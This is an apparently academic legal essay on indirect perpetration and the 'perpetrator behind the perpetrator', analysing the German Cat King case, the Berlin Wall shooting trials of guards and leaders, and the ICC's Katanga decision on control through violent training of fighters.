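German lawyers agree that a person can commit a crime through someone who makes an unavoidable mistake of law. In one of Koch's examples, a neighbour's noisy child keeps a professor of criminal law from marking exam papers. The professor lies to the child's father, telling him that parents still have a legal right to beat their children. The father relies on the professor's expertise and beats the child. The father is not guilty, and the professor has committed the assault through him.

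The Federal Court had to decide whether the fact that R's mistake was avoidable affected H and P's liability. It compared R with someone like the father and found that neither understood at the time that he was doing wrong. R could have known better, but because he did not, H and P did not necessarily have less control. The court concluded that whether a mistake is avoidable does not by itself determine whether the person who caused it is an indirect perpetrator or an instigator.

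The judges instead adopted a case-by-case test. Whether the person in the background is an indirect perpetrator depends on the kind and extent of the other person's error and on the intensity of the influence. He is one, at any rate, if he deliberately causes the error and uses it to start and steer the killing, so that the person in error can be regarded as his tool, even though a guilty one. H and P had produced R's delusions and exploited them. The judges also stressed the close ties among the three, which made it hard for R to escape H and P's influence.

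The kind of error matters because many people commit crimes after someone has lied to them. In Hefendehl's example, a man falsely tells a husband that someone is sleeping with his wife, and the husband beats up the supposed lover. Most German scholars agree that the liar is not an indirect perpetrator. He gave the husband a motive, but the husband understood everything legally relevant about the beating and decided on it himself.

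Koch also describes a 1983 case at the other extreme. A man convinced a woman that he came from the planet Sirius and that she could reach a higher form of existence by leaving her body. He told her that a new body, that of an artist, was waiting for her in a hotel on Lake Geneva. She took out life insurance in his favour and dropped a running hairdryer into her bath, but a defect prevented a fatal shock. The court convicted him of attempted murder, treating the woman as his tool against herself. Unlike R, who knew he was trying to kill someone, she did not understand that she was about to die.

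R's case and the recruit's both lie between these two. Six years of teaching would surely count as intense influence, but it is harder to say what kind of error the recruit made. If the teaching only made him hate the people of the next valley, he resembles the jealous husband, and the leader is an instigator. If he came to believe that killing them was permitted, even if it was illegal, he is closer to R. Many followers of violent movements probably could not say which was true of them.

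### The principle of responsibility

Many German scholars think the court was wrong about H and P. They apply the principle of responsibility, under which R's own guilt rules out indirect perpetration and makes H and P only instigators. Küpper reports that Hans Welzel, a well-known criminal lawyer, considered the perpetrator behind the perpetrator an "Unbegriff", roughly a non-concept. Koch writes that the prevailing opinion supports the court, while Küpper writes that a large part of the literature opposes it. Heinrich (2025) lists the supporters of each view, including Jakobs for the principle and Roxin against it. Herzberg is on both lists because he defended the principle in a 1974 article but had changed sides by 1990.

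None of this helps R, whose guilt both camps accept. Under the principle, the follower's guilt prevents the indoctrinator from being a principal. This is nearly the reverse of exclusion, in which the indoctrinator's guilt clears the follower.

Defenders of the principle argue that only one of the two people can control the act. Co-perpetrators can share control because they are equals, but in indirect perpetration one person is above the other, and control passes to the one above. Kretschmer therefore thinks that a court that convicts R as a responsible perpetrator has already decided that H and P did not control him. Heinrich's version of the argument is specific to mistakes of law. Section 17 makes guilt depend on whether a person could have known that his act was wrong, whether or not he did. If he could have known, the act is legally his own, and nobody behind him can have prior responsibility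 for the part that remains his.

The court's supporters reply that German law already allows several people to control one crime, either as co-perpetrators or by acting independently of each other. This shows that there is no general rule of one controller per crime, but it doesn't quite meet Kretschmer's point, because neither example involves one person controlling another. To show that kind of control, the supporters have to rely on the facts. Koch argues that H and P could direct R as they wished, and that the law's judgment of right and wrong no longer influenced him. This was equally true whether or not somebody else would have seen through the trick.

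Legal certainty is the other main argument for the principle, and probably the better one. The court has to decide whether a person is guilty anyway, so the principle gives judges a fixed line. Under the Federal Court's test, they have to estimate how far an error reaches and how intense an influence was, and two judges could easily disagree. The exception may also spread to other cases. Suppose someone tells an ignorant man that another person's Kandinsky is a worthless scrawl, and the man destroys it. He is guilty of criminal damage but does not know how much damage he is doing. According to Koch, the prevailing view treats the liar as an indirect perpetrator here too. Koch accepts the Cat King judgment but would not extend it to this case.

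The fixed line is less certain than it looks, because judges who apply it must still decide whether a mistake was avoidable. It is not obvious that a man in R's condition would have thought of consulting a clergyman. If the judges had found his mistake unavoidable, H and P would have been indirect perpetrators even under the strict principle, though their conduct would have been the same. Under the court's test, judges at least focus on what H and P did.

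In *Die Architektur der Beteiligungsformen*, Puppe argues that the trouble arises because courts count almost any suggestion that prompts a crime as instigation. When someone has dominated another person, "instigator" therefore sounds too weak, and judges look for a stronger label. She would reserve instigation for a kind of criminal pact, in which the perpetrator commits himself to the instigator and then acts at least partly because of that commitment. Such an instigator would deserve the same range of punishment as a perpetrator.

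Puppe's proposal fits the Cat King case surprisingly well, since H made R swear an oath to kill. But she describes the usual pact as a deal between crooks who both know that they are breaking the law. She mentions fanatical sect members, who may give their leaders' orders more authority than the law. R was much more like them than like a crook making a deal. Describing the case as a pact based on lies about the Cat King also leaves out most of what H and P did to R.

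Whether H and P were instigators or perpetrators could have made a large difference here, even though German courts can punish both equally severely. In German law, murder is an intentional killing with an aggravating feature, such as treachery or base motives, and without one the killing is manslaughter. R attacked an unsuspecting woman from behind, which points to treachery, but commentators disagree about his offence. Hefendehl and Koch call it attempted manslaughter, while the Berlin sheet calls it attempted murder. The Federal Court could not establish that H and P had intended a treacherous attack, but they did have base motives, which made them guilty of attempted murder as perpetrators.

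As instigators, H and P would have been liable for their part in R's crime, but under the courts' rules their own motives could not have turned that part into murder. Kretschmer therefore concludes that they would have been guilty only of instigating manslaughter. This gave anyone who wanted them convicted of attempted murder a practical reason to prefer the court's solution of treating them as principals. That is not a good reason for doing so, because the fault may lie in the rules on instigation.

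### Control without replacements

Roxin's commandant could replace a guard who refused, but H and P had no one to replace R. If R had left the flower shop without attacking the florist, she would have been safe, at least until H and P made another plan.

This makes the charge of contradiction harder to answer than it was for organisations. In an organisation, the guard controlled his own shot and the leader controlled the outcome. In the Cat King case, H and P could control the outcome only by controlling R's decision, and the court held R responsible for that decision too.

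Both claims can still be true if control does not require certainty. R could have asked a priest, and he was guilty because he did not. H and P could rely on him not to ask, because they knew how much he loved H and how much he already believed them. A confidence trickster similarly chooses a victim who could check the story with one telephone call but will not make it.

But their control was weaker than the commandant's. R argued with them, and they needed an oath, a curse and the threat of losing H to get him to the shop. If they had deceived him so completely that he could not have discovered his mistake, he would have been an innocent agent, like the boy with the vial. In cases like this, there is a perpetrator behind the perpetrator only when the belief is strong enough to steer someone who could still have seen through it.

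As with the recruit's camp, the same evidence counted against the indoctrinators and in R's favour, because the rituals showed what H and P had done and explained why R's judgment was so poor. But the court's reasons for holding R guilty did not depend on how guilty H and P were, so the three were not sharing a fixed amount of blame. If H and P had sincerely believed in the Cat King, the court's reason for treating them as principals would no longer have applied, but R would still have been guilty because he could still have asked a priest.

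## The Berlin Wall shootings: conviction of the leaders and of the guards

A frank talk with a priest might have ended R's belief that he had to kill. But if an East German border guard had wondered whether he was allowed to shoot a refugee, his officers, the prosecutors and the courts would all have told him that he was. After reunification in 1990, German courts convicted guards who had fired and also members of the council whose decisions lay behind their orders. Two guards and three council members had to answer for the same death, so the case shows how judges treated people at the top and bottom of one chain of command.

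### Training, orders and rewards

About two and a half million Germans left East Germany between 1949 and August 1961, when its government closed the border and built the Berlin Wall. Prosecutors later put the number of people killed trying to cross at 264, and the 13 August Working Party put it at 938, according to *K.-H. W. v. Germany* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights' judgment on a complaint by one of the guards.

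The orders began with the National Defence Council, a small body of party, government and army leaders that usually met twice a year. The defence minister turned its decisions into annual orders, and regimental commanders passed these down. In September 1962 the council decided that guards must treat people crossing the border as enemies and arrest them or, if necessary, "annihilate" them.

The fullest account of how this reached the guards is in the first border guard judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (1992), which lawyers cite as BGHSt 39, 1. It concerned two guards known as W. and H. Before they started at the border, both said when asked, and without inner reservations, that they would use their weapons against people trying to break through. Their training covered the Border Act of 1982, which allowed guards to shoot to prevent a serious crime. The trial court thought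 that instructors might have presented every attempt to cross the Wall as a serious crime.

Guards learned to shout first, then try to reach the person on foot, then fire a warning shot, and then fire single shots at the legs. They moved to the next step if the last had failed or was hopeless. If none of this worked, they were to keep shooting until they had stopped the escape, and to kill if necessary. The rule of thumb was that a dead refugee was better than a successful escape. Before every shift, the guards heard again that they must arrest or annihilate "border violators".

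A successful escape was the worst thing that could happen to a company of border guards. The guards on duty could expect the military prosecutor to investigate them, while a guard who stopped an escape, by whatever means, could expect praise and a reward. The trial court found no sign that any East German authority had ever objected to a shooting, and after one killing in 1984 the only complaint was that the guards had used too much ammunition.

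Commanders could also suspend the order. During state visits, party congresses and youth rallies, they allowed guards to shoot only in self-defence, at deserters or at people using heavy equipment, and they posted more guards instead. The Argentine commanders had the same power over the disappearances. The suspensions at the Wall may also be relevant to the guards' blame, since anyone who had served through a party congress had seen that the border could be held without shooting refugees.

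### The death of Michael S.

At 3.15 in the morning on 1 December 1984, a 20-year-old called Michael S. put a ladder against the Wall. W., also 20 and the guard in charge of the pair, shouted and fired warning shots. He then fired on automatic from a watchtower 150 metres away, while H., who was 23, fired from the ground. In the five seconds of the climb, W. fired 27 rounds and H. fired 25. One of W.'s bullets hit Michael S. in the back when he already had a hand on top of the Wall. A doctor could have saved him, but secrecy rules that the two guards did not know about delayed his arrival at hospital by more than two hours.

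W. and H. did not think he was a spy or a criminal, and they did not want to kill him. They knew they might kill him and accepted that because they thought the order was binding. On 5 February 1992 the Berlin Regional Court convicted both of manslaughter and gave them suspended sentences of one year and six months for W. and one year and nine months for H. W. fired the fatal shot but got the shorter term, presumably because the court sentenced him under juvenile law.

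The trial court thought the guards had exceeded their orders by not first firing single shots at the legs. The BGH disagreed. Single shots would have been at least a second and a half apart, and Michael S. was seconds from safety, so East German officials would have considered the automatic fire lawful. This made the conviction harder to defend, because the German constitution forbids punishing someone for an act that was not punishable when he did it.

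The judges answered first that a justification does not count if it violates justice intolerably, an idea the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch had formulated after the Nazi crimes. They also held that East Germany's own constitution and the human rights treaty it had joined allowed a narrower reading of the Border Act, under which a guard could shoot to stop an unarmed refugee but not intentionally kill him. On that reading, the killing was already a crime under East German law when it happened.

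That makes the shooting unlawful, but it does not by itself make W. and H. blameworthy. The court accepted that neither had realised the order broke the criminal law, but still held them guilty because, under the military law of both German states, superior orders were no excuse where the illegality was obvious.

The court also refused to treat W. and H. as helpers of the people who had given the orders, although it had treated Stashinsky that way thirty years earlier. The judges left open whether that approach had survived a later reform of the criminal code. They pointed out that W. and H. had been on their own when the refugee suddenly appeared and had some room to decide for themselves.

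Convicting only the guards looked unjust to some lawyers. Wullweber, in *Die Mauerschützen-Urteile*, objected that the first two trial judgments had convicted the men who fired and cleared their superiors of blame. This is the opposite of exclusion, and stopping there would be odd, since the guards had no part in making the policy they acted on.

### The National Defence Council

In September 1993 the Regional Court convicted three members of the council. Heinz Kessler had been a senior general and later defence minister, Fritz Streletz had been the council's secretary, and Hans Albrecht had been a regional party leader. The case concerned seven deaths between 1971 and 1989, and each man was held responsible only for those that occurred after he joined the council. Mines killed five of the victims, and guards shot the other two, including Michael S.

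The trial court convicted Kessler and Streletz of instigating manslaughter and Albrecht of aiding it. It declined to call them indirect perpetrators, because the guard who fired made the final decision on whether and how to shoot. The same freedom to decide had helped to make W. and H. principals.

On 26 July 1994 the Federal Court overruled it (BGH 1994, BGHSt 40, 218). The court accepted that someone is not usually an indirect perpetrator if the person who carries out the crime makes no mistake and is fully capable of guilt. But it made an exception for a leader who knowingly uses an organisation in which his decisions set off regular procedures, so that his contribution leads almost automatically to the crime. It added that such a leader exploits his subordinates' unconditional readiness to commit the crime and wants the result as the outcome of his own conduct.

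The three men met this description. The minister could not issue the basic orders for the border without the council's decisions, and the council's members knew that soldiers carried out the orders because they received reports of the dead. At a meeting in 1971, Kessler heard that a new fragmentation mine had fatally wounded 75 per cent of the game animals it hit in tests. He asked whether the makers could fill it with hard rubber balls instead. Honecker, the party leader, rejected the idea, and Kessler later took part in the council's decisions to lay more of the mines.

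According to the judges, a leader in this position often controls events far more firmly than someone who uses a deceived or mentally ill person. The Cat King case supports their view, because H and P had to overcome R's objections, whereas the council only had to approve a report.

The judges described the academic debate at length, including Roxin's conditions, but did not make replaceability part of their own test. Their test therefore avoids Ambos's objection about the missing replacement at the Wall. However, "regular procedures" is a vaguer idea, and it doesn't explain how one guard's decision can be both free and nearly automatic. The court answered that the leaders knew the guard still had to decide and also knew that his decision would not obstruct them. This answer depends on how reliably guards obeyed, and the evidence for that was good. The problem hardly arises for the five people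 killed by mines, because nobody had to make a decision at the time.

The judges expressly left open whether the guards were guilty. They did not need to decide this, because the leaders would be principals either way. Two years earlier, the same court had convicted W. and H. without ruling on the guilt of anyone on the council. Its two judgments about the death of Michael S. therefore did not depend on each other. If the blame for his death had been a fixed total, the court would have had to work out the guards' share before it could determine Kessler's.

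Reclassifying the men as principals did not change Kessler's sentence of seven and a half years or Streletz's of five and a half. The BGH called both sentences mild but acceptable, given the men's personal circumstances. The change did matter for Albrecht, because the trial court had given him three and a half years as an aider, below the five-year minimum for a principal. In BGH (1999), the court applied the same reasoning to members of the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body.

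### What an indoctrinated soldier could recognise

K.-H. W., born in 1952, took his case further than any other guard. He enlisted for three years in 1970 at the urging of his father, a career officer. On a February night in 1972, he and another guard saw Manfred Weylandt, aged 29, swimming away from East Berlin. They shouted, fired warning shots, and then fired five bursts of two shots each. One bullet hit Weylandt in the head and he drowned. The guards received a medal and 150 marks. The authorities told Weylandt's widow that he had killed himself.

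In June 1993 the Berlin Regional Court convicted K.-H. W. of manslaughter and gave him one year and ten months of juvenile detention, suspended. It accepted that he had gone through intense political indoctrination in an army that demanded absolute obedience. But it held that even a private should have seen that shooting at an unarmed person was inhumane. The judges added that he could have fired into the water without fear of punishment, because nobody can trace the path of a bullet under water.

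If K.-H. W. had wanted to spare Weylandt but feared the military prosecutor, he could safely have missed on purpose. That he didn't suggests that he either believed he ought to hit the swimmer or did not think of missing. His defence therefore had to rest more on what the army had taught him than on fear of punishment.

The Federal Court upheld the conviction on the day it decided the leaders' case. K.-H. W., Kessler, Streletz and Albrecht then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which rejected their complaints together on 24 October 1996. It explained that the ban on retroactive punishment is absolute because citizens can trust criminal laws made by a democratic parliament, and that people cannot claim the same trust in a state that makes killing a serious crime on paper while encouraging its soldiers to kill.

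That answer was enough for the leaders, who had helped to create the practice. For the guard, the court also had to apply section 5 of the West German Military Criminal Code, under which a soldier who commits a crime on orders is guilty only if he realises that the act is unlawful, or if that is obvious from the circumstances he knows. Lawyers often describe this test as asking whether the order was plainly criminal.

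The constitutional judges read "obvious" strictly. The illegality had to be plain, without further thought or inquiry, to an average soldier with the defendant's knowledge, and a soldier had no duty to check. This standard is more lenient than the one applied to R, whom the court expected to consult someone. The difference seems fair, because a guard who asked would have been told that the shootings were legal.

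The judges also admitted that the line between a crime and a lawful act might not have been clear to an ordinary soldier, because the East German leadership had itself told the guards that shooting was justified. A court therefore had to show in detail why the individual soldier could recognise that he was undoubtedly breaking the criminal law, "in view of his education, indoctrination and other circumstances". The fact that the killing was a grave violation of human rights was not enough by itself.

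The judges acknowledged that the lower courts had not examined the facts by that standard, which should have put the conviction in doubt. They still upheld it because, in their view, the lower courts had shown that killing an unarmed fugitive with sustained fire was so dreadful that its wrongness must have been obvious "even to an indoctrinated person".

The court had asked for a finding about K.-H. W. himself but accepted one about the kind of act he had committed. That finding did not depend on what he had learned at school or from his father, so it would have applied equally to any other guard who shot an unarmed swimmer. The earlier case also casts some doubt on it, because W. and H. had failed to see what was supposedly obvious to everyone.

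The court's position is more defensible if "obvious" describes what a soldier ought to see, given what he still knows. The training had taught guards that the border came before a refugee's life, but there is no sign that it had taught them refugees were less than human, as the camp leader taught his recruit. A guard could therefore still believe that killing a harmless person is terrible, and it is reasonable to blame him for not applying that belief. It would be harder to justify blaming someone whose teachers had destroyed the belief. The court's formula also depends heavily on the victim being unarmed. BGH (1996) concerned a guard who had shot at an armed soldier deserting to the West, and an appeal to what everyone can see is much less persuasive in that case.

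### The judgments in Strasbourg

The cases then went to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 7 of the convention forbids convicting someone for an act that was not an offence at the time. The court had to decide whether each man could have known from the law that he was committing a crime, not decide again whether he was guilty. It gave both judgments on 22 March 2001.

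The first was the European Court of Human Rights' *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001). Eggleston (2001) reported for Radio Free Europe that a court had sentenced Egon Krenz, East Germany's last communist leader, to six and a half years in 1997 for his part in the shootings. The judges unanimously rejected the three leaders' complaint (Oxman and Rudolf, 2001, *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany and K.-H. W. v. Germany*). The leaders had deliberately kept up a practice that they knew, or should have known, flagrantly violated their own country's law.

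In K.-H. W.'s case, the judges wrote that they could not simply apply this reasoning to him. He had been a 20-year-old soldier who had gone through the indoctrination given to young recruits, had to obey orders, and faced an investigation if a refugee escaped. The judges therefore looked for reasons other than the leaders' guilt to think that he could have known.

The European Court of Human Rights found such reasons by fourteen votes to three. The constitution and the criminal code were available to everyone, and under the code, soldiers could not rely on orders that plainly broke the criminal law. K.-H. W. had also volunteered for three years, when every citizen knew what happened at the border, so he should have known that he might have to fire on unarmed people. The Court held that "even a private soldier could not show total, blind obedience" to orders that flagrantly violated human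 rights and East Germany's own legal principles.

The argument from volunteering is the weakest of these. It traces his responsibility back to an earlier, freer choice, which makes sense for a man who gets drunk and then drives. But K.-H. W. volunteered at about 18, under pressure from his father, after growing up under the same indoctrination. The argument from the written law is better, though it assumes that a young soldier would trust his own reading of the code over that of every official he had met.

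Judge Pellonpää dissented, joined by Judge Zupančič. Judge Bratza summarised Pellonpää's view as being that a soldier indoctrinated to protect the border at all costs could not reasonably have foreseen that it was a crime to shoot someone who ignored a shout and warning shots. In a separate dissent, Judge Cabral Barreto stressed that trials for acts committed under a former regime strain the ban on retroactive punishment.

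Bratza saw considerable force in Pellonpää's view and voted with the majority only "with some hesitation". He accepted that K.-H. W. could hardly have expected anyone to prosecute him, but he distinguished this from whether K.-H. W. could foresee that he was committing an offence. On that question he deferred to the German courts, because the swimmer had been defenceless and threatened nobody. The distinction is sound, since people often know both that something is a crime and that they will get away with it, but it does not by itself show that K.-H. W. knew he was committing a crime.

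Pellonpää's objection, as Bratza reports it, concerns what the soldier could understand. It would be just as strong if a court had acquitted every member of the National Defence Council, so it is an argument for excusing him because of his own state of mind and does not rely on displacement. Judge Loucaides, who voted with the majority, attacked displacement more directly. He thought the killing was also a crime against humanity, and that it would be absurd if only the organisers of mass murder, and not the people who knowingly carried out their plan, could be guilty of that crime.

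### Why the guards' sentences were lighter

| Person | Position | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Heinz Kessler | Council member, later defence minister | 7 years 6 months |
| Egon Krenz | Last communist leader | 6 years 6 months |
| Fritz Streletz | Secretary of the council | 5 years 6 months |
| Hans Albrecht | Council member, regional party leader | 5 years (5 years 1 month with sentences from another case) |
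| K.-H. W. | Guard, aged 20 | 1 year 10 months, suspended |
| H. | Guard, aged 23 | 1 year 9 months, suspended |
| W. | Guard in charge of a pair, aged 20 | 1 year 6 months, suspended |

The gap between the sentences is large, but it doesn't show how the courts compared a leader's blame with a guard's for a single killing. Kessler's sentence covered seven deaths. That averages about 13 months per death, less than any of the guards received for one, although courts don't calculate sentences that way and the guards stayed out of prison. Two of the guards also benefited from juvenile law.

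In 1996 the constitutional judges gave two reasons for accepting K.-H. W.'s sentence. The wrong he had done "as the recipient of orders" differed in gravity from the wrong the leaders had done "as givers of orders", and the lower courts had counted the "special political situation prevailing in the former GDR" in his favour. The Strasbourg judges also approved of the German courts taking account of "the differences in responsibility" between him and the leaders.

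The political situation looks like an ordinary mitigating factor. The judges did not spell out what it included, but it presumably covers the indoctrination and the pressure to obey, which were both part of the position K.-H. W. was in.

The comparison between those who gave orders and those who received them is more ambiguous because, like the Jerusalem judges' ranking, it fits either division or coexistence. But what the leaders did was worse than what K.-H. W. did because they kept up for decades a policy that killed people, while he carried it out once, and neither fact depends on the other. An order can also count in a soldier's favour when the person who gave it is blameless, because the pressure to shoot is the same.

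The dates also support this. The Regional Court sentenced W. and H. nineteen months before it convicted any member of the council, and K.-H. W. three months before. This is not proof, because the judges may well have already believed that the leaders were guilty. But W. and H. received their suspended sentences in one of the two early trials in which, according to Wullweber, the court had cleared the superiors of blame. It is therefore hard to say whom the court would have blamed instead of W. and H., if that was why their sentences were light.

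## Germain Katanga: violent training as a means of control

East Germany's National Defence Council had an army, a border law and military prosecutors to make its guards obey. Germain Katanga led a militia in a rural part of Congo, and prosecutors at the International Criminal Court had to explain how he could count on similar obedience from his fighters. The judges who sent his case to trial in 2008 suggested that a leader can secure obedience by abducting children and training them violently. This adds something close to indoctrination to the theory of control over an organisation, but it also makes it harder to describe the people who obey as free and responsible.

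The case concerned an attack on Bogoro, a village in the Congolese district of Ituri, on 24 February 2003. According to the International Criminal Court's *Summary of Trial Chamber II's Judgment of 7 March 2014* (2014), at least 800 civilians lived there, most of them Hema, and a mainly Hema armed group had a camp in the middle of the village. Ngiti and Lendu fighters surrounded Bogoro before dawn, while people were asleep. They killed villagers with guns and machetes in their houses, as they fled and while they hid in the bush. They asked victims their ethnic origin, and several people pretended not to be Hema to save their lives. The judges counted at least 60 dead, including 30 murdered civilians, of whom at least 13 were children. They were sure that the fighters had killed far more people but could not identify the other victims.

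Prosecutors charged Katanga as the leader of the Ngiti fighters and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui as the leader of the Lendu fighters. They alleged that the two men, acting jointly through their fighters, had committed crimes including murder, attacks on civilians, pillaging, rape and sexual slavery. They also accused both men of using children under fifteen in the fighting.

### Stakić and the Yugoslavia tribunal

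Another international court, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), had already applied a related theory and then dropped it. Milomir Stakić was a doctor who became the leading Serb politician in Prijedor, a municipality in Bosnia, during a 1992 campaign to drive out its Muslims and Croats. Prosecutors did not allege that he had carried out the crimes himself. In July 2003 an ICTY trial chamber convicted him as a perpetrator behind the direct perpetrators and sentenced him to life imprisonment. The presiding judge, Wolfgang Schomburg, had previously sat on Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

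The trial chamber called its approach "co-perpetratorship". The summary in the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Milomir Stakic* (2003) defines co-perpetrators as people who agree, openly or silently, on a common goal and pursue it through coordinated cooperation and joint control over the criminal conduct. Typically, one of them has skills or authority that another lacks. Stakić had civilian authority and worked with a police chief and army officers who had armed men.

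Neither side had appealed the use of co-perpetratorship, but the appeals judges in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Milomir Stakic* (2006) reviewed it anyway. They held that it had no basis in the tribunal's settled case law or in customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, and applied the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise to the same facts instead. Under that doctrine, a person who takes part in a group's common criminal purpose and intends its crimes is liable for them. He can also be liable for further crimes if he could foresee them and willingly took the risk. Nobody in the group has to control anybody else. Schomburg later wrote that the 2003 judgment could be seen as a dissent from the mainstream.

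The appeals judges had good reason to be strict. The United Nations created the tribunal in 1993, after Stakić's crimes, so its judges could fairly apply only rules that already bound him when he acted. But a theory can describe a leader's control correctly even if states had not accepted it by 1992. Judges at the International Criminal Court could therefore set the Stakić ruling aside in 2008. Their first source of law is the Rome Statute, which expressly covers committing a crime through another person, and they turn to customary law only where the statute leaves a gap.

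### Obedience through training

At that stage the judges had to decide only whether there were substantial grounds to believe the charges, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. They took most of their test from Roxin, including the requirements that the organisation be hierarchical, that the leader have real authority over it and that it have a supply of replacement subordinates. The leader must also know what makes his subordinates obey. Someone who orders a crime in the ordinary way may be only an accessory, but a leader who can rely on almost automatic obedience essentially decides whether and how the crime will happen.

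In paragraph 518 of the decision, the judges wrote that features of an organisation other than replaceability can also secure automatic obedience, and that a leader may achieve it through "intensive, strict, and violent training regimens". Their example was abducting minors and subjecting them to "punishing training regimens" in which they learn to shoot, pillage, rape and kill.

Roxin came close to this in 2006, when he added another basis for the leader's control, the subordinate's readiness to act. But he was thinking of influences that come with belonging to a lawless organisation. The judges described a leader who deliberately uses violence to produce this readiness in children he has taken by force. This might be called control by conditioning, meaning training that makes someone obey almost without deciding to.

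A leader can be equally certain that an order will be carried out whether he conditions one recruit or has several who can replace each other. Suppose that half of all untrained recruits would refuse to shoot a prisoner. If a leader has seven of them, who decide independently, he can order each in turn until one obeys, and the chance that all seven refuse is less than one in a hundred. A leader with a single recruit can become about as certain by training him until his chance of refusing is only one in a hundred. Only the second leader has changed a recruit, since the first leader's recruits are still as likely to refuse as when they arrived.

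The leader who spent six years on one recruit was not a principal under Roxin's original theory, because he had nobody else to send. In paragraph 518 the judges treat training as an alternative to replaceability, which seems to help a prosecutor in such a case. But two paragraphs earlier they wrote that the organisation must be large enough to supply replacements. If training alone can secure obedience, it is hard to see why the number of other recruits should matter. The judges did not have to resolve this, because they thought that both kinds of control were present in Ituri.

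As evidence that the fighters were replaceable, they relied on a witness who said that about 1,000 of Katanga's fighters and 375 of Ngudjolo's had taken part in the attack. As evidence of conditioning, they pointed out that the fighters were young, had been brutally trained and were loyal to the military leaders of their own ethnic group, so they were likely to obey "almost automatically, without asking any questions". Instructors had trained children with violent methods and given them machetes, spears and guns when the training ended. One witness said that Katanga preferred bodyguards under fifteen because they carried out orders without objecting. Another said that many children in the Lendu camps served in the military police, who arrested soldiers for causing trouble.

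If that is right, some of the children who had been trained to obey also made sure that others obeyed. Witnesses described plainer threats too. One said that Katanga had told him he shot twelve of his own men for causing disorder around Lake Albert. So the fighters may have obeyed because of training, loyalty or fear of being shot. The judges did not need to separate these causes to decide whether Katanga could rely on his fighters, but anyone judging a particular fighter would have to try.

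### How free a conditioned fighter is

Paragraph 518 comes shortly after the judges quote Roxin's view that the subordinate is "still a free and responsible agent". Roxin could say this about a replaceable guard because the commandant's control did not depend on changing the guard's mind. This view is much harder to defend for a child whom a militia has abducted and beaten into obedience. More thorough conditioning strengthens the case that the leader controlled the follower, but weakens the case that the follower acted freely. If the training left a fighter unable to refuse, he would be an innocent agent, and the leader would be a principal without any special theory.

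Predictable obedience does not by itself excuse anyone, though. Colleagues may be certain that a nurse will never steal morphine and still credit her for her honesty. She is reliable because she understands what stealing would mean and does not want to do it. A fighter may obey just as reliably because he hates the people he is ordered to kill. Even if a leader can count on almost automatic obedience, a court judging the follower still has to find out why he obeys.

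Duress covers only imminent threats, so it may excuse a fighter whose leader holds a gun to his head, but may not excuse one whose leader beat him for months until the gun was no longer needed. Brutal military training would not usually meet the treaty's strict test for mental disease either. An adult whom the militia had conditioned very successfully could therefore be fully responsible in law, although he may have had less chance of refusing than the man with the gun at his head.

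Paragraph 518 is therefore legally consistent. The treaty allows for a guilty direct perpetrator, and its excuses are narrow enough to leave many conditioned adults guilty. It is less clear whether such adults deserve much blame. One fighter told investigators that he had been ordered to kill everyone in Bogoro's houses and that he and the others did so for an hour. "It was an order," he said. "I had no choice." If he meant that someone would have shot him, that would support an excuse. If he meant that refusing had never occurred to him, that might support mitigation. If he only preferred not to think of it as his own decision, that would support neither.

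The judges' example also concerns minors, whom the court cannot try. The older form of indirect perpetration is enough for a ten-year-old with a machete, because hardly anyone would think him fully responsible. The idea of a perpetrator behind the perpetrator matters for older and freer members of the same militia. Paragraph 518 is easiest to defend as a rule that makes the leader a principal in both cases, without implying that the child and the adult volunteer are equally guilty.

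A follower conditioned by a leader is probably less to blame for his wrongdoing, and the damage to his judgment is enough to explain why. This explanation doesn't require the leader to take over some of the follower's blame, as he would have to if blame were divided between them.

### Van den Wyngaert's objection

One of the three trial judges, Christine Van den Wyngaert, rejected the theory altogether. She explained why in *Concurring Opinion of Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert* (2012), issued when the court acquitted Ngudjolo in December 2012, about fifteen months before its verdict on Katanga. In the court's first trial, that of Thomas Lubanga, Judge Adrian Fulford had already distanced himself from the wider theory of control over the crime.

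Her main argument was based on the words "another person" in Article 25(3)(a). She found no sign that the states that wrote the treaty meant "person" to include an organisation. Article 22 requires judges to interpret the definition of a crime strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, and she thought this must also apply to the rules on who counts as having committed a crime. She doubted that anyone, inside or outside Congo, could have known before the court's first decisions that Article 25(3)(a) contained such an elaborate theory. She also objected to a court for the whole world importing a doctrine from German law, and cited a critical article by the German scholar Thomas Weigend on the concept's "unexpected career".

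Van den Wyngaert objected even more strongly to a further step in the 2008 decision. Ngiti and Lendu fighters would not take orders from each other's leaders, so Katanga could not have controlled the Lendu fighters himself. The pre-trial judges solved this by combining two forms of commission. If Katanga and Ngudjolo were acting jointly, and each controlled his own men, each could be held responsible for what the other's men did. The treaty covers committing a crime jointly with another "or" through another person, and the judges read "or" as allowing both at once. Van den Wyngaert rejected that reading of "or", replying that someone who says he will be successful as a doctor, a lawyer or a business executive does not mean to be all three.

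The ethnic loyalties also weaken the argument from replaceability. A thousand Ngiti fighters could replace one another, but a Lendu fighter could not simply replace a Ngiti one who refused Katanga's order, because each group was loyal to its own leader.

Van den Wyngaert's own reading of the words "through another person" is close to paragraph 518. She wrote that the leader must subjugate the will of the person who carries out the crime, and that this "domination of the individual will" is the real criminal act. Power over an organisation could be evidence of such domination but not a substitute for it. The leader and the follower would not have to know each other. On this reading, a commander who has children beaten until they obey is a much clearer case of indirect perpetration than a minister who can rely on someone in a large bureaucracy to carry out his order.

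Her reading therefore resolves most of the problem with the organisation, but not the problem with the follower. If a leader is a principal only when he has dominated another person's will, the objection that the follower cannot also be fully responsible becomes stronger. She did not discuss this objection at length, and the treaty did not require her to. The Cat King case gives one possible answer, since R could still have asked a priest even though his deceivers dominated him, but a child in a militia camp would rarely have had anyone comparable to ask.

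The majority replied in the International Criminal Court's *Judgment pursuant to article 74 of the Statute* (2014). They agreed that the theory's acceptance in some national legal systems was not decisive, but argued that the structure of article 25 supported it. The article distinguishes people who commit crimes from people who contribute to them, so judges need a test to tell them apart. Physically carrying out the crime cannot be the test, because the article also covers people who commit crimes through others. Intent does not work either, since the treaty requires the same intent from principals and from some accessories. The majority therefore settled on control over the crime.

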